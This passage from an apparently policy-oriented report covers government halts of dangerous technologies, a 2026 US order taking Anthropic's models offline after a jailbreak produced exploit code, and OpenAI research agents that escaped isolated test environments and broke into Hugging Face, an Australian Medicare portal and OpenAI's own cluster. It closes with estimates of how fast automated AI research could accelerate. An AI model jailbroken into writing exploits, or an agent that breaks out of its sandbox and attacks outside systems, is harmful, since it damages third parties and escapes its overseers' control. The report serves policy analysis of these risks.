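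Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Engineers had sealed the well by then, and the department had new safety rules ready. He was also under pressure from the Gulf states, where a government estimate that September put temporary job losses from the moratorium at 8,000 to 12,000. Even so, the department approved no new deepwater wells of the kind covered by the moratorium until 28 February 2011. An agency that issues permits can thus prolong a halt by withholding them, which is harder to challenge in court than an order.

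### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to defend their own and other systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking. Three days later the US government forced both offline.

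The cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model's safeguards fail to block them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government found out on Thursday 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

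At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the officials mentioned a national security threat but would not describe it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both versions were offline by about 10 p.m.

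Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He did not order the company to switch anything off. The licence requirement applied until further notice, and violations carried civil and criminal penalties. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a French student in Boston use Fable 5, or to give access to a Canadian engineer at its own offices.

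Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect at once. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law gives the Commerce Secretary no general power to recall a dangerous product, but Lutnick achieved the same result by restricting foreigners whom the company could not identify.

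He used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a letter binds the company at once, without the usual rule-making procedure. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

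Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

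The order also affected OpenAI, which had received no order itself. OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, while it discussed the release with officials, according to Axios. A person familiar with the June order had already called it a "de-facto licensing regime". Other developers had no legal duty to ask permission, but they had just seen that the government might issue a similar order if they did not.

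### Whether Anthropic's research had to stop

Lutnick's letter restricted who could receive two finished models. Its published wording did not require Anthropic to stop its research, and the company could still train a successor, run experiments and use its computers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available even to customers. Employees who were American citizens or permanent residents could lawfully keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at work. Anthropic trained the new classifier while the order was in force, so at least some of its technical work continued.

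The order barred employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents from using either model without a licence. Axios reported that the company felt the effect immediately because many foreign-born workers needed access. Anthropic could presumably have kept the models running for its other employees, since an employer knows its workers' immigration status but not its customers'. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

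This internal restriction lasted two weeks for Mythos 5. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), removed the licence requirement for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". It left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, but Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so it would have been an adequate substitute for most research. Officials gave the laboratory's own staff access to the more dangerous version before they restored public access to the safer one. That order was sensible if the danger was hostile hackers, but it would have been the wrong order if the danger had been AI systems improving other AI systems inside the company.

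### What made fast orders possible

Each order used authority that existed before the incident, but authority alone does not explain how quickly governments acted. The Interior Department already had the authority when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, but took five weeks to use it. It spent part of that time on the safety report. Part also went on a change of political direction, because President Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling only three weeks before the explosion.

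As with statutes, a list of famous orders leaves out the occasions when officials had a power and did not use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA could have grounded the model at once. Its analysts estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the model three days later, which was 135 days after the first crash and after most other countries had grounded it.

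Having few people to give orders to also helped officials act quickly. Sliney needed to reach only the FAA's own control centres, which were already talking to the pilots. The seven German reactors belonged to four companies, and in June 2026 Lutnick had to deal with only one company. Leading AI development is similarly concentrated, so an official who wanted to halt it in one country would probably need to give orders to only a few organisations. Finding everyone who runs a less advanced model that they have downloaded would be much harder.

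Officials could also see whether people obeyed. Controllers watched the aircraft descend on radar, grid operators could tell that a reactor was producing no power, and a drilling rig is hard to hide. Anyone with an account could check whether Fable 5 was offline. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company has stopped an experiment on its own computers, and Lutnick's order did not require such checks.

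The government was also unusually ready to act against Anthropic. Officials had been arguing with the company for months over military uses of its models, and the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. An administration that trusted the company more might have accepted its explanation, or at least waited until after the weekend to act. The one-day response is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government would act against a developer it was on good terms with.

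### What made the orders fragile

Lawyers began to find weaknesses in the June order within days. Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might serve military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet he applied it to foreigners everywhere. It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally does not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

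The government could have argued that remote access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology itself, because someone who sends the model enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programs in the form that computers run can also be reverse-engineered with effort, yet the export rules do not count showing them to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

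Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal framework was at least plausible. In his view, export law best fits a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so an order covering only the weights would have left the public service running and affected only foreign employees. The legally safest version of the order would therefore have done nothing about the danger officials had in mind.

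The factual case was also thin. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. Fable 5 had written exploit code for only one flaw, and when Anthropic tested other models on that flaw, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. Officials replied that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. They did not publish the evidence, so outsiders had to decide whom to believe, knowing that Anthropic had a product to sell and the government had a grudge.

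On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the consultation procedure in the statute. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, which nobody had stated publicly. Five days later a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. As with the drilling moratorium, the challenge came from an indirectly affected business. Anthropic needed the goodwill of the officials who had issued the order, and it negotiated instead. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit.

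Another case suggests how a court might have reacted. In late February and early March 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic's lawsuit led to a ruling, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". The judge called the measures illegal and baseless, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Those measures punished the company in a contract dispute, so they are not a close precedent for a safety order, but the case shows that American judges will examine the evidence even when the government invokes national security. Members of Congress have since proposed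 an explicit power to order AI shutdowns, which would remove some of the doubt about the government's authority, though the government would still need evidence.

Still, court rulings did little to end these halts. The judgment on Biblis came almost two years after the order, and Judge Feldman's injunction lasted less than three weeks before Salazar replaced the moratorium with a better-argued one. The cost of the halts was a more persistent threat to them. A halt is most popular on its first day, when people are frightened and the losses have barely begun. Support tends to weaken as people lose wages and profits and the danger gets less news coverage. Officials themselves lifted the American orders, after two days, 18 days and four and a half months.

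Only the German halt became permanent, because parliament passed a law while the reactors were still off. The law also had a stronger legal basis than the ministry's order. The accident in Japan was not enough to justify closing Biblis for three months by order, and in May 2011 the government's own expert commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, which weakened the case that Biblis posed an immediate danger. But when the utilities challenged the law, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out even without new evidence about German reactors. The court upheld most of the law and required compensation for some of the losses, which the government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

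## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of a foreign government and of another company. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. The two incidents are more direct evidence about AI than laws on drugs, oil tankers and reactors. Because nobody has reported any injuries, they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster with victims. They are better evidence of how long people take to notice that an AI system has done something wrong, and then to report it.

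### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident involving Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and data, began at OpenAI in May 2026, while OpenAI was training several research models that it never planned to release. OpenAI had cut off many of the training environments from the internet and given the agents in them no way to communicate, but some agents got online and communicated anyway. An internal team saw signs of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the managers who dealt with it did not realise the cause. Staff repaired the system, and OpenAI resumed testing how well the models could hack.

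OpenAI had switched off some of its public models' safeguards for those tests to find out the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. On 9 July, one of them looked for answers in someone else's application on a cloud service. On 10 July, another found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 and 12 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, spread through its systems and obtained some private data.

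Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, with help from its own AI tools. On Thursday 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement agencies. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not yet know whose model was responsible. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On Sunday 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster there, and a security alert finally led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on Monday, and OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on Tuesday 21 July.

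On Thursday 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. This was 12 days after the break-in and two days after the admission. The text came from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The speed is less surprising because the text, like the drug bill of 1937 and the oil bill of 1989, already existed when the incident happened.

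Obernolte could not have learned much from the incident, because OpenAI had published so little about it. On the day he introduced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. The company promised a full report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the admission, along with an independent one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

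OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did some of the people who want AI development to slow down. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that the story suited a company preparing to sell shares, since investors take a dangerous model to be a powerful one. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards itself. These are fair criticisms of how OpenAI told the story, but Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI said anything. If an official had tried to restrict OpenAI's research that week, the company's lawyers could have argued that turning off the safeguards made the test conditions unusual, and answering that argument would have taken time.

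OpenAI slowed some of its research without being ordered to. It locked away the model chiefly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity". The administration had forced Anthropic's models offline over a jailbreak, but it issued no comparable order to OpenAI after a break-in. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Such vetting would not have helped, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

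### The breach of the Medicare portal

When all this happened, the victim of an earlier intrusion still did not know about it. Early on Friday 19 June, while the order against Anthropic was in force, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed.

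OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

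Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* on 24 September. The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. A more harmful theft might have gone unnoticed for just as long, because copying files leaves the originals in place.

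### How long the public had to wait

The table counts days from each break-in, taking 11 July as the start at Hugging Face.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim finds out | Within 5 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 9 days | Within 54 days |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 10 days | 97 days |
| Public gets a detailed account | 46 days | 157 days |

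Hugging Face found out quickly because it is a technology company that watches its systems closely, and it chose to publish what it found. Services Australia noticed nothing. The agents' last week inside OpenAI's network had no outside victim, so only OpenAI could have reported it. Automated AI research would take place on similar internal systems, where the relevant delay might also begin well before any break-in. An OpenAI team saw the first signs in late May, but the alert came nearly eight weeks later, on 19 July, because the people who saw the signs and the people who could act on them did not put the facts together.

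OpenAI took up to 54 of the 97 days in the Medicare case to notice the breach. It then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, and published its full report on Hugging Face during that time. The government took another 14 days to tell the public. A legal deadline for reports could shorten the second delay, and some American states now have one.

California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. If Australia had had the same rules and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the government would have heard by 27 August under California's deadline and by 15 August under New York's. That would have saved 14 or 26 of the 97 days. A deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't discovered the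 incident, and it may discourage the company from looking very hard.

California's deadline also probably did not cover either incident. The state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reports go to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential, so a company could meet the deadline without the public learning of the incident.

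Two cases cannot establish a typical delay, and they are probably not a fair sample, since an incident that nobody discovers has no disclosure date and can't be included. But they suggest that the first stages of the response lag can take from a week and a half to more than three months, before a legislature starts work.

### Congress from July to December

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Smaller developers would have fewer duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's first sponsors came from both parties and included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. But it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and some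 AI safety campaigners. The oil-spill bills had also stalled over whether federal law should override state law.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress more than any other event. He had left after four months and given up his shares, and on 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action within three days. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks before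 Coxon's post.

The break-in did matter once members of Congress were paying attention. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025 and cited recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of human control. Like the Enron reforms after WorldCom, an old proposal regained attention after a second shock, although here the second shock was only a set of warnings.

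When the warnings came, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session, and some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in Washington until they passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson made clear that the House would not act before the recess.

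Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled the most drastic bill on 23 September, when the House was already due to be away. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders had said earlier that month he also wanted to pause advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have put developers under closer scrutiny, but neither would have halted research. A fourth bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

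Johnson gave several reasons for doing nothing. He thought the industry's talk of human extinction was overstated, and he said that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. He also said the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Chalmers had met the same argument at West Point, but Johnson had the power to keep a bill off the House floor. Johnson's suggestion that companies slow themselves down is hard to reconcile with his concern about China, since a company that slowed down alone would also fall behind Chinese competitors.

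President Trump went further and called the danger a "hoax". He wrote that industry leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt them, that President Xi had promised not to stand in the way of AI in China, and that AI would be the greatest engine of economic growth in history. He also argued that Congress did not need to act, because "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". His Commerce Secretary's action against Anthropic in June gives that last claim some support, but an official who thinks the danger is a hoax is unlikely to use such a power against it.

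Republican leaders in the Senate were less dismissive but had no bill ready. Majority Leader John Thune was still drafting one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and doubted that it would gain much support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. By 16 September there was almost no chance of action before the election, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

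Public opinion was not the obstacle to restrictions. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026), though it is easy to agree on "guardrails" because the word covers everything from a yearly audit to a ban. In the midterm exit polls, over half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Hickok and Rotenberg, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers.

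AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". In the letter, which had no legal force, he proposed a select committee on AI and asked the next leader to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", the activity that a backlash would have to stop (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen's reply, also without legal force, set out a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

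In early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, none of these bills had become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will expire. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committees must approve it again.

The new majority will not be able to pass laws on its own, either. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills need 60 votes there. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 in the Senate if every senator voted. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him, the United States may get no binding federal law on AI research before his term ends in January 2029, two and a half years after the break-in.

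The delay so far does not show that Congress is unusually slow about AI. The quickest of the six American statutes that followed past disasters took eight months, and most of those disasters were far worse than the Hugging Face incident. A catastrophe that killed many people might also change Republicans' minds in a way that researchers' warnings could not. The record of 2026 shows that members of Congress can introduce a bill within days, but that a bill's introduction is almost useless for predicting when developers will have to obey a new law.

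### Australia's plans

Unlike Trump, Albanese wanted regulation. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the day after reports of his United Nations speech, his government was considering a law enforcement response and new laws for 2027. It also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its own agencies.

On 10 November, 47 days after the breach became public, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to heavily penalise companies that refused independent checks of their models or did not promptly report security incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*,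 2026). Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said no one should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

The Australian government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the first binding duty will come more than six months after the breach. It will probably come much later, because officials must also set up and staff the regulator. New Zealand's gun ban came much faster, but it prohibited objects that anyone could recognise, whereas Australia has to decide what a safe model is and who is competent to check it.

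Albanese did not propose to halt anything either. He said that AI could not simply be turned off and that the task was to shape it in Australia's interest (*Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, The Straits Times, 2026). The safeguards would apply to companies operating in Australia. The country hopes to attract data centres, and a very large one is under construction outside Sydney with OpenAI's involvement. This gives the government some influence over OpenAI, but using it could put the data centres it wants at risk.

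### State laws that needed no disaster

California already had a law on advanced AI in force when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and New York's governor had signed one. Illinois's governor signed another that month, almost certainly too soon for the incident to have prompted it. None of the three laws was a response to a single disaster.

| State bill | Introduced | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
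| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote both of the state's bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. He asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, built on their report, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 requires large developers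 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who reveal serious dangers.

About 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. The RAISE Act will have taken 22 months from introduction to effect, more than half of them after the governor signed it. These times are similar to those of the disaster laws, which suggests that legislators can pass a law in a year or two without a disaster if a few of them keep trying and the law doesn't require very much.

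These laws require fairly little. The New York law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but these will begin two years later than the audits in SB 1047 would have. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop research after an incident. In California, the bill with the shutdown requirement failed and the milder one passed, much as the industries of the 1930s had hoped would happen with drug legislation.

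Such laws can be in force before an incident, so nobody has to wait for the legislature afterwards. Congress might remove that advantage. If it passed the FRONTIER Act as written, the federal law would override state rules on AI development for three years and require federal audits and incident reports instead. If the state rules lapsed before the federal ones were ready, the first American law to follow the Hugging Face break-in would temporarily leave developers with fewer duties than they had on the day of the break-in.

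## How long automated AI research might take to run its course

AI systems have not yet taken over AI research, so every estimate of the takeoff duration, T, comes from a model or from someone's judgement. Much of the disagreement between published estimates is about r, the returns to software research. Some of it arises because forecasters choose different start and end points for T.

### How better software could speed up its own development

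The fastest route to a takeoff is probably better software. A company can use a better algorithm immediately, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson therefore consider what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research and the stock of chips stopped growing on the same day. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so progress would be faster than in this analysis. "Software" here means everything except the hardware: the design of the model, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work with copies of itself.

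Automation would suddenly increase the number of researchers, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might take a lot of computing power to run, so the useful workforce could be much smaller at first. Human researchers were then doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that automation would cut this to a month or two.

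Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three papers and finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The arithmetic then gives infinite progress after eight months, although real software would reach physical limits first.

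Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The versions differ in whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two each time. Two is the threshold because the workforce also doubles each time.

### From r to a timetable

The same reasoning gives a formula for how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. Suppose E is the total research effort ever put into AI software, and S is the software's efficiency. Each doubling of E brings r doublings of S, so in suitable units S = E^r. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI systems supply all the effort, and effort grows in step with software, they also work twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

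When r is exactly one, the exponent is zero, so every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens at other values of r if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
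| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2 the tenth doubling takes 11 days, while at r = 0.8 it takes nearly five months. The two cases look much more alike at the start. After three months the software would be about eleven times as efficient in the faster case and six times as efficient in the slower one. Someone outside the company without a good measure of software efficiency might not be able to tell which case was under way.

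A takeoff that eventually fizzles out can also improve AI a lot first. Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of leading systems in early 2025, including gains from new chips. But the takeoff would start from AI that could already do all the research.

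### The evidence on r

Researchers can estimate r before automation by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of software efficiency. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None of these is the kind of software that would automate research, but Eth and Davidson report a preliminary Epoch analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

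Counting researchers is a crude way to measure research effort, because a field can double its numbers by admitting weaker candidates. The estimates also leave out some kinds of progress. Developers improve a model after its main training run, for example by teaching it to use tools, and more efficient training lets them build models with new abilities as well as cheaper copies of old ones. Eth and Davidson think each of these omissions could raise r by up to a factor of two, which takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, but their scenario holds it fixed.

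The final range for r includes the threshold of one. In the simple case above, ten doublings would take 85 years at the bottom of the range and a little over three months at the top. The evidence on r therefore supports taking a fast takeoff seriously, but it is far too weak to show that one would happen. The value of r must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far above the first automated researchers that limit lies.

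### Experiments and training runs

The drop from 1–4 to 0.5–2 reflects a serious objection, which is that the discoveries of the past decade may have come more from extra experiments than from extra thinking. If so, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone found a way to train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once they know the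 answer, and move towards research that needs few chips, such as finding better ways to prompt a model.

These replies are plausible but incomplete. Each new scale of hardware let researchers test algorithms they couldn't have tested before, and some of the easiest discoveries may have come from those tests. With the hardware fixed, researchers would have no new scales to work at. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this and leave the question open.

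The other bottleneck is training time. The main training run of a leading model can occupy large data centres for several months. If every new generation of AI takes that long to train, a software doubling time of a few days is impossible, however clever the researchers are.

The need to train each new model would delay an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it, because researchers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Suppose a training run takes two months and new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company can use a factor of three to shorten the next run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. If the first run took two months and each later run took two thirds as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would be over within six months. This argument assumes that each generation brings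 enough progress for both a better model and a shorter run, which someone who expects low returns would deny.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns these considerations into a simulation. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company keeps these systems for its own use and that its computing power stays constant. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

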